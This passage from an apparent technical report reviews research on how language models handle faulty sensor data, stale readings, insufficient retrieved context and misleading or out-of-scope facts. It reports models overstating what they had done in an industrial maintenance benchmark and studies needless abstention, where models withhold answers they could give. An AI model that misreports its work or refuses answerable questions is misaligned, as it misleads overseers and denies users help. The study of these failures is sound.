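| Missing | No readings from 02:00 to 05:00 | Compare the number received with the number expected |
| Drifting | Readings fall further below the true temperature each month | Compare with a calibrated thermometer |
| Stuck | Exactly 5.0 °C for six hours | Look for an unusual lack of variation |

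Each check depends on knowing what is normal. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on smart homes, defines a stuck sensor as one whose readings stay constant for longer than expected. To detect missing data, *A Governance Model for IoT Data in Global Manufacturing* (2026) compares the number of readings received with the number expected from the sampling rate and operating schedule, so that a machine's planned shutdown does not look like a fault. Drift is the hardest to notice because each reading looks plausible. The US CDC's guidance for vaccine storage, *Temperature Monitoring Equipment*, recommends calibration tests every two to three years or on the manufacturer's schedule.

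A working sensor can also mislead if the system only compares its reading with a fixed limit. An alarm set at 8 °C never sounds for milk kept at 6.5 °C, although that temperature shortens the milk's shelf life from about 160 hours to 96. In *Beyond Thresholds*, Sofat and Sodhi (2026) therefore designed a framework for refrigerated transport that gives a language model four numbers: the remaining shelf life, the current rate of spoilage, the uncertainty of the estimate and the risk that the product will spoil before it arrives.

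To find the uncertainty $U$, the software calculates the shelf life $L$ 500 times, each time with slightly different temperatures and a different initial number of bacteria:

$$U = \frac{\text{standard deviation of } L}{\text{mean of } L}$$

If the results average 96 hours with a standard deviation of 12, $U$ is 0.125.

The language model, Microsoft's Phi-4, then recommends one of five actions, such as changing the route or the thermostat setting. In simulated journeys, it chose the best action 99.5% of the time. But a rule-based system scored 90.9% without intervening in any shipment, and an exhaustive search without a language model scored 100%. Removing the uncertainty estimate made no significant difference to the choices.

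The tests of sensor quality covered only random noise. When the noise's standard deviation rose from 0.5 °C to 1.5 °C, the average error in shelf life grew from 2.9 to 8.0 hours. Sofat and Sodhi did not test late, missing, drifting or stuck readings. $U$ would probably not reveal a stuck sensor, because the software assumes the same noise for every reading and so treats readings from a sensor stuck at 4 °C as no less certain than those from a working one. A better test could follow *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), which adds one fault at a time to clean recordings and measures how much the forecasts worsen.

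### A temperature reading twenty minutes old

Many vaccines must stay between 2 °C and 8 °C, and temperatures outside that range can make them ineffective, as Chojnacky (2012), in *Accurate Cold Chain Temperature Monitoring Using Digital Data Logger Thermometers*, explains. Suppose a clinic's refrigerator fails at 14:00, when it is at 7.2 °C, and then warms by 0.1 °C a minute. At 14:20 a nurse asks whether to move the vaccines. The latest reading is from 14:00, and the model's context contains only this:

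```
fridge_temp: 7.2
```

The model replies that the temperature is within range and the vaccines can stay. In fact, the refrigerator has reached 9.2 °C.

*ChurnBench* (2026) calls this a freshness error, meaning an answer that is wrong now but was right at the time of the data. An answer that was right at neither time is a reasoning error. A more capable model would not help here unless it had more information, such as:

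```
fridge_temp: 7.2 °C
uncertainty: ±0.5 °C
measured_at: 14:00
now:         14:20
max_age:     3 minutes
```

The uncertainty alone would not prevent the mistake, because 6.7–7.7 °C is still within range. The timestamp shows that the reading is 20 minutes old, but the model still has to judge whether that is too old. A maximum age removes the need for that judgment, and ordinary software can enforce it by replacing any older reading with "current temperature unknown". The model should then ask the nurse to check the display.

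The right maximum age depends on how close the reading is to the limit and how fast the temperature can rise:

$$\text{maximum age} = \frac{\text{limit} - \text{reading} - \text{uncertainty}}{\text{fastest warming rate}}$$

A reading of 7.2 °C can be relied on for (8 − 7.2 − 0.5)/0.1 = 3 minutes. A reading of 4 °C can be relied on for 35 minutes, so it would still be good enough after 20. CDC recommends devices that can record at least every 30 minutes. That may be adequate for a temperature history, but this refrigerator could warm by 3 °C between two readings.

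The stated uncertainty matters even when the reading is new. A reading of 7.7 °C could mean a true temperature of 8.2 °C, so the system could not confirm that the vaccines were within range.

The timestamp must also record when the sensor took the measurement. *Decision Age* (2026) warns that a timestamp added after processing makes data look fresher than they are. If the clinic's software stamps the reading when it arrives at 14:18, it appears two minutes old and passes the check. A sensor clock that is 18 minutes fast has the same effect.

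Conditions can change again before anyone acts on an answer. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) recommends recording what each decision depends on and rechecking it when a relevant change takes effect. If the nurse decides to use a backup refrigerator, the system should check that refrigerator's temperature again just before the move.

### When a person contradicts the sensor

Suppose the sensor shows 9.2 °C, but the nurse insists the refrigerator is working normally. Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026), in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, tested four models on 576 such conflicts. In one, motion data show a person walking who claims to be sitting at a desk. On tasks of this kind, the models sided with the person 88.8% to 100% of the time, even though the sensor was right.

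The models tested had only 4 to 35 billion weights, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial models. They also received raw figures, such as an average acceleration of 0.2801, which most people could not interpret either. The problem was less severe when the sensor data were easier to understand, so a message such as "9.2 °C, above the 8 °C limit" should work better than a bare number.

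Zhang and colleagues also tried to correct the bias by adjusting the models' internal calculations. Accuracy on the motion tasks rose from 0–1.6% to 21.9–27.5%, but random guessing among the four possible answers would score 25%.

### Tests on industrial equipment

Factories and data centres combine many of these difficulties. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 141 maintenance tasks based on maintenance records and 2.3 million readings from four chillers and two air-handling units. The best model, GPT-4.1, completed 65% of the tasks when it could choose each step after seeing the previous result, but only 38% when it had to plan every step in advance, probably because early mistakes carried over into later steps. Flash-Fusion's plans are less prone to this problem because they use a single table whose columns are known in advance.

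One task is to forecast Chiller 9's energy use. Its power readings were exactly 0.0 for several days because it was not running, so the correct response is that there is too little data for a forecast. A dead sensor could produce the same zeros, so the power readings alone do not show whether the chiller was off or the sensor had failed.

In 122 cases across about 881 runs, the models also overstated what they had done. Letting the specialised agents ask for clarification raised Llama 4 Maverick's completion rate from 59% to 66%.

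In *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) attribute many of the models' failures on industrial asset tasks to getting the data rather than reasoning about them. Models miscounted events, for example, or invented sensor readings. When they put the data into a knowledge graph and had GPT-4 write queries, it passed 82–83% of 139 tasks, compared with a published 65% for the original design. They built the graph specifically for this benchmark, so a new site would need similar work. On tasks that needed several agents, the graph version passed only 40%, mainly because many required forecasts that a query cannot produce.

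Newer models can write forecasting programs themselves. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, gave AI agents two hours to study data from some machines and write a program that detects faults, estimates wear or predicts remaining life. They then ran the program on machines or operating conditions that the agent had not seen. Across 24 datasets, they scored each program by how much of a simple baseline's error it removed:

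$$S = 100\,\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{E}{B}\right)$$

Here $E$ is the program's error and $B$ is the baseline's, so a score of 50 means the program's error is half the baseline's. GPT-6 Astra averaged 43.0 and Kimi K3 39.7, while two models small enough to run on a factory's own computers scored 14.3 and 16.5. In a comparison on four of the datasets, only 6 of 30 implementations of published methods beat Astra's designs.

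Access to the readings accounted for most of Astra's advantage. Its plans beat a weaker agent's by only about 1.5 points when it worked from a task description alone, but by 6 to 13 points when it could study the data first. All of Astra's programs ran, but 8.6% of them predicted worse than the simple baseline.

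## When the retrieved text does not contain the answer

A SQL query that matches nothing returns an empty result, and software can detect when a sensor stops reporting. But a similarity search always returns the k nearest passages, even if none of them contains the answer, and those passages often mention the right people and places.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied what models do when the retrieved text does not contain the answer. They first sorted questions by whether the retrieved text was enough to answer them, which helps to separate errors caused by the search from errors caused by the model.

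### A definition that needs no answer key

A context $C$ is sufficient for a question $Q$ if and only if $Q$ has at least one plausible answer $A'$ given the information in $C$. "Plausible" means that $A'$ could be an answer to the question, so if $Q$ asks where somebody was born, $A'$ must be a place.

The definition requires only that some such answer exists, so a rater can apply it without knowing the right one. To test entailment, a rater must check whether the context supports a particular answer chosen in advance. Reference answers are available in benchmarks but not when a system answers real users.

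Context can therefore be sufficient and still wrong. On the day of the broken boiler, the opening hours table was sufficient context for the Harbour library's closing time, although the 18:00 it gave was wrong. Joren and colleagues allow this on purpose, because they wanted a test that works when nobody has the true answer and is unaffected by errors in a benchmark's reference answers.

Some cases are harder to judge. If the question is where Bob was born, a context that says only that his mother was born in New York is insufficient. It would be sufficient if it also said that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

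If the question is "What sport does Mia play?", the context might describe a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. This context is sufficient because it includes enough detail to tell the two apart and an answer for each. A good reply would give both answers.

Suppose the question is "What country does Ali live in?" If the context includes only the fact that Ali lives in Paris, it is insufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas as well as in France. It becomes sufficient if it also includes the fact that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. This makes France almost certain but doesn't strictly prove it, so the definition leaves some room for judgement. Contradictory or inconclusive context counts as insufficient.

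### How often models answer anyway

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro as an automatic rater, with instructions and one worked example. On 115 difficult items that people had labelled, it was right 93% of the time (8 errors), with a margin of error of about five points either way. Checking whether the reference answer's words appeared in the context gave the right label 81% of the time.

They then applied the rater to three question sets:

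| Question set | Questions | Context | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA (facts that change over time) | 452 | Web pages that people chose | 77.4% |
| Musique (two to four hops) | 500 | 20 passages supplied with each question | 44.6% |
| HotpotQA (one or more hops) | 500 | Top five passages from a Wikipedia search | about 44% |

More than half of the Musique questions (55.4%) thus lacked sufficient context, although they came from the part of the set labelled answerable.

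The next table gives the percentage of right answers, first with sufficient context and then without it. A language model did the grading.

| Model (2024) | FreshQA | Musique | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.1 / 44.1 | 83.4 / 61.4 | 71.9 / 59.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 / 41.2 | 83.4 / 49.5 | 67.5 / 49.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 / 33.3 | 74.0 / 40.4 | 66.7 / 38.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5 / 6.9 | 23.3 / 10.1 | 64.1 / 37.9 |

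The three larger models answered wrongly or abstained on between 11% and 33% of the questions even when the context was sufficient. When it was insufficient, they often gave a wrong answer when they should have abstained. Of the 115 items with human labels, 52 lacked sufficient context. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 21 of these wrongly, Claude 19 and GPT-4o 8.

Adding retrieval also made models abstain less. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate dropped from 100% to 18.6% and Claude's from 84.1% to 52%. Part of this drop is appropriate, since retrieval makes more questions answerable. But Joren and colleagues suspect that having any context makes a model more confident.

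### Right answers without enough evidence

Surprisingly, the larger models answered correctly 35–62% of the time without sufficient context, according to the paper's summary. Much of this comes from knowledge stored in the models' parameters. GPT-4o, for example, answered 48% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with no context. But models also got some questions right that they had missed without retrieval, and Joren and colleagues looked at examples to find out how.

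Sometimes the model answered correctly by luck. A guess at a yes/no question is right half the time, and guessing which of two bands has more members is only slightly harder. If a question is ambiguous, the model may happen to pick the interpretation the grader had in mind.

In other cases the context supplied part of the answer and the model's memory supplied the rest. For example, one question was which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The context lists the film's actresses but not their roles in the series. A model that has memorized the roles in the series but not the film's cast needs the context to answer. Its answer can be correct even though the context supports only part of it.

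The rater also made mistakes. GPT-4o's 61.4% on Musique is suspiciously high for questions that need several facts, so the rater may have missed some connections between passages. On the 52 items that people had labelled insufficient, the five models tested were right only 8–23% of the time, though people had chosen those items to be hard.

### Better search or better abstention

Overall accuracy is a weighted sum. If $s$ is the share of questions with sufficient context, $a_S$ the accuracy on those and $a_I$ the accuracy on the rest, then

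$$\text{accuracy} = s\,a_S + (1-s)\,a_I$$

GPT-4o answered 71.2% of Musique questions correctly. The context was sufficient for 44.6% of the questions, and GPT-4o got 83.4% of those right. It also got 61.4% of the rest right, so nearly half of its right answers came from questions without sufficient context.

Suppose better search raised $s$ by 30 points and left the two accuracies unchanged. GPT-4o would gain 0.30 × (83.4 − 61.4) = 6.6 points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which depends more on its context, would gain 10.2. Even with perfect search, each model would still not answer 16.6% of the questions correctly.

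Search can raise $s$ only if the source contains what is missing. If no page gives the Harbour library's Sunday hours, the best the system can do is abstain. That does not raise accuracy as defined above, so the benefit appears only when wrong answers and abstentions are counted separately. The same weighted sum works for each of them. This table applies it to Gemini 1.5 Pro on the 115 labelled items, where $s$ was 54.8%:

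| | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 50.4% | 23.5% | 26.1% |
| Search finds enough for half of the insufficient cases | 67.3% | 12.5% | 20.2% |
| Model abstains on every insufficient case | 46.1% | 46.1% | 7.8% |

The figures in the second and third rows are calculated rather than measured in experiments. Better search is more useful to a user who wants as many right answers as possible, but better abstention is more useful where a wrong answer would be harmful, because it removes 70% of the errors and lowers the share of right answers by only 4.3 points.

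Of Claude's 21 wrong answers on these items, 19 came without sufficient context, so abstaining in those cases would have removed nearly all of its errors. GPT-4o had sufficient context for 8 of its 16 wrong answers, and neither remedy would prevent those.

### Deciding when to answer

Always abstaining on insufficient context would be a bad rule for GPT-4o on Musique, where it would throw away 34 points of right answers. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence:

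1. Measure confidence. A commercial model gives its two likeliest answers with a probability for each. An open model answers 20 times and then judges several times whether its answers are right.
2. Label the context. FLAMe, a rater smaller than Gemini, reads the context in chunks of 1,600 tokens and calls it sufficient if any one chunk is.
3. Estimate the risk. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, predicts whether the answer will be wrong.
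4. Apply a threshold. The system answers if the risk is below it and abstains otherwise.

With invented weights, the third step might be

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1 - 3c - u)}}$$

where $c$ is the model's confidence and $u$ is 1 for sufficient context and 0 otherwise. At a confidence of 0.8, the risk is 8% with sufficient context and 20% without. At 0.4, it is 23% and 45%. A threshold of 30% makes the system abstain only in the last case, so a confident model may still answer without sufficient context. A hospital could set the threshold at 10%, and the system would then answer only in the first case.

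Researchers judge such a method by its coverage, the share of questions it answers, and by its accuracy on those questions. At the same coverage, adding the sufficiency label to confidence raised accuracy by 2–10% in the settings where it helped. The gain exceeded 10% for Gemma on HotpotQA at low coverage and 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage. Gemma showed no gain on Musique, probably because it got so few questions right that its confidence alone identified most of the errors. Rating chunks separately may also have limited the gains, since a question that needs facts from two chunks can look unanswerable from either one alone.

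### Missing evidence and false evidence

An explicit instruction to abstain is cheaper than a second model. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested it on three open models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights. The models answered the same questions under four qualities of context, always with five passages. These are the results when the prompt told them to abstain if the context lacked the information:

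| Context | The five passages | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | All support the right answer | 79.3% |
| Degraded | Three support it, two are merely related | 79.0% |
| Missing | All are merely related | at most 1% |
| Misleading | One supports a wrong answer, four are merely related | 41.6% |

Software made the misleading passages by replacing the right answer with another name, date or number of the same type. In a passage about who sang a song, for example, it changed Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. When the models answered using these passages, 63% of their answers repeated the planted error. Asking them to reason step by step before answering lowered the answer rate only to 37.8%.

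The altered passage is sufficient context by Joren and colleagues' definition, so a model that checks only whether it has enough information should answer. Setiawan concludes that the instruction makes the model check only that.

Comparing the answer with the one the model gave without any passages caught more planted errors and cut the rate to 13.3%. But the models then answered only 33.4% of the questions whose context fully supported an answer, because their memories were too poor to serve as a check.

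Small models also do worse when evidence is incomplete rather than absent. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told 12 open models with up to 32 billion weights to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered in 40.0–99.3% of such cases, many of which lacked just one needed passage. For example, the context might name the director of the film *Parasite* but leave out when he was born.

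Chen and colleagues also warn that a test can be too easy if researchers create its unanswerable questions by pairing passages with unrelated questions. A program can then separate answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly by counting shared words. The same method does little better than chance when people write the unanswerable questions about the passage itself. Their own detector, RINSE, combines three checks and runs before the model writes anything. It ranked the sufficient version of a case above the insufficient one 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a frontier model asked to make the same judgment.

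The context may also cover only some parts of a question. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested this with 30 cases. In one, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score is needed and whether an average of 70% is enough. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts the context did not cover. Adding one instruction to answer only from the context and to say which parts it did not cover reduced this to 0%.

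The remaining problem was exaggeration. For example, where the material said that most programmes require a score of 6.5, the answer said that the score needed is 6.5. With the instruction in place, Haiku 4.5 found such additions in 2% of its own answers to covered parts, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger judge, found them in 17%. The 0% figure rose only to 2% with the stronger judge.

### Needless abstention

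A system that abstains on everything never gives a wrong answer, so a test of abstention also has to include questions the model should answer. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, wrote 54 questions about invented companies, products and people, which no model could answer from memory. They then removed the supporting documents to make 54 unanswerable versions, and added six cases with contradictory or cut-off text. Each model took the test in Japanese and English. The table averages the two:

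| Model | Abstained when it should | Abstained needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.9% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 6.5% |
| o3 | 82.5% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.7% | 21.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the most careful of the 15 models and also the most likely to withhold an answer it could have given. GPT-5 came within about four points of Claude on carefulness with a quarter as many needless abstentions, while Llama did badly on both measures, so the relationship is not simply a trade-off.

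The set has only 54 questions, so each is worth nearly two percentage points and the rates are unstable. Claude needlessly abstained on 20 questions in English but only 8 in Japanese, although the English questions are translations of the Japanese ones. Many models also abstained when a long table was split into pieces that arrived out of order. The pieces together contained all the evidence, so the remedy in that case is to prepare the documents better.

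Needless abstention is easy to overlook in a working product. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) reports that in a third of the failures in pilot runs of one commercial system, the system abstained even though the search had found the answer.

### Newer models and repeated searches

More recent models have not solved the problem. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 of them on questions about the video game Minecraft and let them search the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. Of the 1,000 questions, 300 were about features that the wiki documented only later, such as copper horse armour. A model asked about this armour therefore found plenty about horses and other armour, but not the number needed to answer.

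Without retrieval, the models replied that they lacked the answer on an average of 17.1% of these 300 questions. One search raised this to 56.4%. Joren and colleagues had found that retrieval reduced abstention, but they counted abstentions on all questions, including those that retrieval made answerable.

Letting the models search up to two more times lowered the rate again, to 46.4%, and raised accuracy on the answerable questions by less than a percentage point. Retrieving ten passages instead of five also lowered the rate, possibly because more searching turns up more passages that seem to contain the answer. GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after one search, but after further searches it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes.

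Among the newest models in the test, Gemini 3 Flash abstained correctly on 71.3% of the unanswerable questions after one search and GPT-5 mini on 70.3%, and both attempted at least 95% of the answerable ones. Both are smaller, cheaper models, and their makers have since released stronger ones. Among the 20 open-weight models, larger ones were more accurate, but size had no significant link with correct abstention. Across all 27 models, release date had no significant link with it either.

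Some models failed in a different way, by treating an incomplete source as complete. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour "is not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore give 0 points of protection, when the correct number is 4. This closed-world assumption is like concluding that a patient has no allergy because nobody recorded one. The prompt did not include a warning that the game might contain newer items, and Thakur and colleagues did not test whether adding one would help.

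### Training, and whether memory may fill the gap

Joren and colleagues also tried to train a model to abstain. They took 2,000 Musique questions, changed the answers to "I don't know" for 400 that had insufficient context, and trained Mistral 7B on the result. Abstentions instead fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, had far more success by training the model on each question with three different contexts. The first supports the right answer, the second adds conflicting passages, and the third keeps those passages but removes the support. The model learns to answer in the first two cases and abstain in the third. Because the question stays the same, the model must use the evidence to decide whether to answer.

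Compared with a version of Qwen3-8B trained only on the first two cases, this cut the share of unsupported questions answered from 100% to 0%. Accuracy on supported questions stayed at 66.1%. When the unsupporting passages came from unrelated questions instead, the model still answered 66.6% of unsupported questions.

Li and colleagues count any answer without support in the context as a failure, even if the model can answer correctly from memory. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026) disagree in *ERA*. In their scheme, a model that can reliably answer from memory should do so when the search fails, and should abstain only when neither its memory nor the context is enough.

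The stricter rule can stop a model from answering questions about well-known facts that it would otherwise get right. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was instructed to answer only from its context and given true but off-topic passages. The model abstained in all 147 runs, but it got 83.7% right when it had no context and no such instruction. For instance, it could name the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team, but replied "Not enough information" when the passages were off-topic.

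For general knowledge, Shin and colleagues' rule seems better, especially if the system marks which answers come from the model's training. A university's admissions assistant should follow the stricter rule, because the entry score a model learned in training may be last year's.

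## True facts about the wrong year, place or person

An out-of-scope fact is a true fact about a different time, place or entity from the one in the question. For example, if the question is about this year's entry score, last year's score can mislead even when it comes from a retrieved page. Fact-checking the page does not help, because nothing on it is false.

*Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) describes how AI can merge true facts about different people or firms into a false answer about one of them. Forrester reports that two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech.

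### One question, three contexts

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, measured how often out-of-scope facts mislead models and compared them with plain falsehoods. One of their questions asks for Nebraska's basic minimum wage on 1 January 1997, which was $4.25 an hour. They wrote three one-sentence contexts for it:

| Context | Date it gives | Wage it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 January 1997 | $4.25 |
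| Out-of-scope | 1 January 1998 | $5.15 |
| False | 1 January 1997 | $5.15 |

The model chooses from five options: $4.25, $5.15, two wages from other years, and "Insufficient information". The out-of-scope and false contexts both support $5.15, so the question and the options cannot explain any difference in their effects. Only the false context contradicts the correct one, because the wage can be $4.25 one year and $5.15 the next, but not both on the same day.

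The dataset, MisleadQA, has 959 such questions. About minimum wages, there are 400, which use Federal Reserve Economic Data, a public database from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The out-of-scope context changes the date in half of these and the state in the other half. Another 367 come from SituatedQA, a set of questions whose answers depend on time or place, such as who was India's prime minister on a certain date. The last 192 come from AmbigDocs and are about different things that share a name. Ohio, for example, has an Adams Township with 2,091 people in Clinton County and another with 790 in Coshocton County.

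Wang and colleagues tested six open-weight models: three sizes of Qwen3 (8, 14 and 32 billion weights), Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and OLMo 2 13B. They turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode and made every model reply with a single letter, so none could work through the question in writing.

### What the contexts did to answers the models already had

With no context, the models answered 48% of the questions correctly on average. The researchers then looked only at the questions each model had answered correctly, so a switch to $5.15 must come from the context. The last four rows also leave out the few questions (under 1%) that a model got wrong when given only the correct context.

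| Contexts, in order | Right | Shared wrong answer | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope | 56.8% | 29.3% | 12.2% |
| False | 17.9% | 75.4% | 6.4% |
| Correct, out-of-scope | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Out-of-scope, correct | 98.3% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Correct, false | 95.2% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| False, correct | 58.9% | 38.1% | 2.7% |

Adding the correct context cut the error rate, averaged over both orders, to 0.9% for out-of-scope facts and 21.0% for false ones. Out-of-scope facts therefore cause errors mainly when the search has missed the correct fact.

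Whether the 75.4% is a failure depends on the system's purpose. A grounded system should normally rely on its source over its memory, and nothing in the false context shows that it is false. The 29.3% is harder to excuse because the date in the sentence plainly differs from the date in the question.

The 29.3% is an average over six models whose rates differed widely. OLMo 2 chose the wrong answer 72.8% of the time, and the other five did so between 16.4% and 26.1% of the time. The rate also differed by kind of question. It was 7.6% for SituatedQA's questions about places and 73.6% for questions about things that share a name. These two groups also differ in wording and subject, so the gap does not prove that shared names are harder than places.

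Some of the "known" answers were probably lucky guesses. A random guess among the four wages is right 25% of the time, and the models got only 33–48% of the minimum-wage questions right. In a check on 200 questions, Wang and colleagues kept only those that a model got right with the options in three different orders. The error rate fell from 27.7% to 18.4% for out-of-scope facts and from 71.1% to 55.3% for false ones, so firmer knowledge seems to prevent some of these errors.

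### Whichever passage comes first

The order of the passages had little effect with out-of-scope facts but a large effect with false statements. When the false passage came first, the models chose its answer about ten times as often as when it came second. They also rarely abstained, although the two passages directly contradicted each other.

Other studies have found the same preference for early evidence. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, gave six small models 920 yes/no health questions, each with one correct and one incorrect web page. All six did better when the correct page came first, averaging 82.5%, against 71.4% when it came second. Reversing the order changed 11% to 25% of a model's answers. According to *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), models are less likely to abandon an answer when the evidence confirming it comes first.

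The size of the effect is much less predictable than its direction. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 favoured the first passage throughout, but the strength of the preference varied about fivefold with the wording and layout. MisleadQA puts the contexts after the question, so the first context's advantage could come from being first or from being nearest the question. In an exploratory test on 200 questions in *Mixing Matters* (2026), changing the prompt template almost removed one model's preference for early passages.

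In a real system, the search ranking usually sets the order of the passages, and it ranks them by similarity, not truth. The correct and false sentences about Nebraska differ in one number, so their embeddings should be nearly identical and their order is close to arbitrary. As a check, a system could run the question twice, with the passages reversed the second time, and treat a changed answer as a warning.

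### Noticing the mismatch, and being told to look for it

Wang and colleagues tested whether the models had failed to notice the wrong year. For 200 of the questions, they asked the models in a separate request whether each context matched the question's entity, time and place. The models accepted all the correct contexts but recognised only 62.4% of the out-of-scope ones.

Models were less likely to choose a context's wrong answer after judging the context not applicable, but they still did so 20.3% of the time, compared with 66.1% when they had judged it applicable. The judgement and the answer came from separate requests, so it is unclear whether the models detected the mismatch while answering.

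This suggests having a program discard any context the model rejects before the answering step. Gemma 3 identified 194 of the 200 out-of-scope contexts and rejected none of the correct ones, so such a program would have removed 97% of the misleading facts. With Llama 3.1, which identified only 65, it would have removed about a third.

A simpler remedy is to instruct the model to use only evidence that applies to the exact question, ignore its own knowledge, and abstain if the evidence is missing or contradictory. When the only evidence provided was an out-of-scope fact, this instruction cut wrong answers from 29.3% to 15.1%, but it also raised abstentions from 12.2% to 77.9% and cut right answers from 56.8% to 7.0%. Most of the added abstentions replaced answers that the models had been getting right from memory.

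The instruction requires models to abstain here, so that loss is intended, unlike the losses elsewhere. With only the correct context, accuracy over all 959 questions dropped from 98.7% to 91.3%. Qwen3 8B fell to 77.9%, while Qwen3 32B stayed at 99.4%. When the correct and false contexts appeared together, the models abstained in 44.5% of cases, up from 1.7%, although the instruction required them to abstain every time.

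### Earlier tests of context against memory

Researchers had studied conflicts between context and parametric knowledge for years, mostly with false contexts, and their results seemed to contradict each other. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two of the best-known studies. Longpre et al. (2021) replaced the right name in a passage with a wrong one, and models kept their own answer about 47% of the time. Xie et al. (2024) used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata's explanation is that swapping a name leaves other details that still fit the original name, so the passage looks wrong.

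*ClashEval* (2024) found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus were far more likely to abandon a right answer when the context was wrong than to keep a wrong answer when the context was right. When the model was right and the context wrong, GPT-4o switched to the context's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3% of the time. When the context was right and the model wrong, each kept its own answer only about 4% of the time.

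*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that context influences models least on facts that change over time or are in dispute. This is a problem for grounding, since changing facts are a main reason to ground a model.

### Larger models, and models that reason

Wang and colleagues left larger commercial models and models that reason before answering untested. Other experiments cover parts of the gap.

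Size alone does not make a model resist false context. Jeripity Venkata put one false sentence before each of 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the false sentence 98–99% of the time. The small models in MisleadQA followed false context less often, but they could also abstain. On a set of 100 questions, telling the three large models to answer from their own knowledge instead of the document cut the rate to 6–12%. The open models Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 still followed the false sentence 51% and 71% of the time. A similar warning also helped little for the older Qwen2.5 14B in *When Context Misleads* (2026), where accuracy fell from 91.5% without context to 42.0% with misleading context.

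The leading models can therefore ignore a document when told to, but they rely on it by default. This ability is of limited use for grounding, because whoever writes the instruction rarely knows in advance which document is wrong, and searching is pointless if the system disregards every document it finds.

Out-of-scope facts have misled larger models too. *TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-4o and a Claude model, on 1,000 questions about Iran in English and Farsi. One question asks which country the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh's first wife came from. She was Swiss, but the hint truthfully describes his second marriage, to a German student. Such hints lowered accuracy by 25% on average.

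Newer models do very well when they have the right facts for comparison. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models had to decide which of two scientists fitted an ambiguous description. With both profiles in the context, the Claude, GPT and Gemini models made at most 5 errors in 2,925 questions. This agrees with MisleadQA's finding that correct context almost cancels the effect of out-of-scope context, so that finding probably holds for newer models too. It is much less certain how often the newest models are misled by an out-of-scope fact without the correct one.

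Reasoning may help less than expected. Two models in *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) gained 10 and 13 points from reasoning when they had no extra information, but little or nothing when they were given misleading information. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave models a graduate economics exam with a red herring added. Models that reason by default scored higher overall, but they lost about as much accuracy to the red herring as models that cannot reason. However, a red herring in an exam differs somewhat from a wage from the wrong year, which a model may catch if it writes out both dates.

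### Storing the year, place and unit with each record

MisleadQA's contexts are easier to judge than most real passages because each one states the year, place or person it applies to. A web page may give the year only once, in its title. When a system splits the page into passages, one may contain only the sentence "The minimum wage is $5.15 an hour". If the question is about 1997, that sentence is much like the false context, which misled the models far more often than the dated one.

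True facts attached to the wrong name can also mislead models. Havaldar and Santus (2026), in *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, inserted one company's name into Wikipedia summaries of another, as a faulty database merge might. Larger models, including GPT-5, were generally less affected than small ones but still adopted some of the false details.

Each record should therefore carry its own scope:

```
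measure:    basic state minimum wage
place:      Nebraska
applies_on: 1998-01-01
value:      5.15
unit:       US dollars per hour
```

Labels alone are not enough, because the small models often overlooked a date they were shown. Software should compare each record's fields with the question and withhold records that do not match. For the 1997 question, it would drop this record, and if no others remained, the model would receive an empty result instead of a plausible wrong number.

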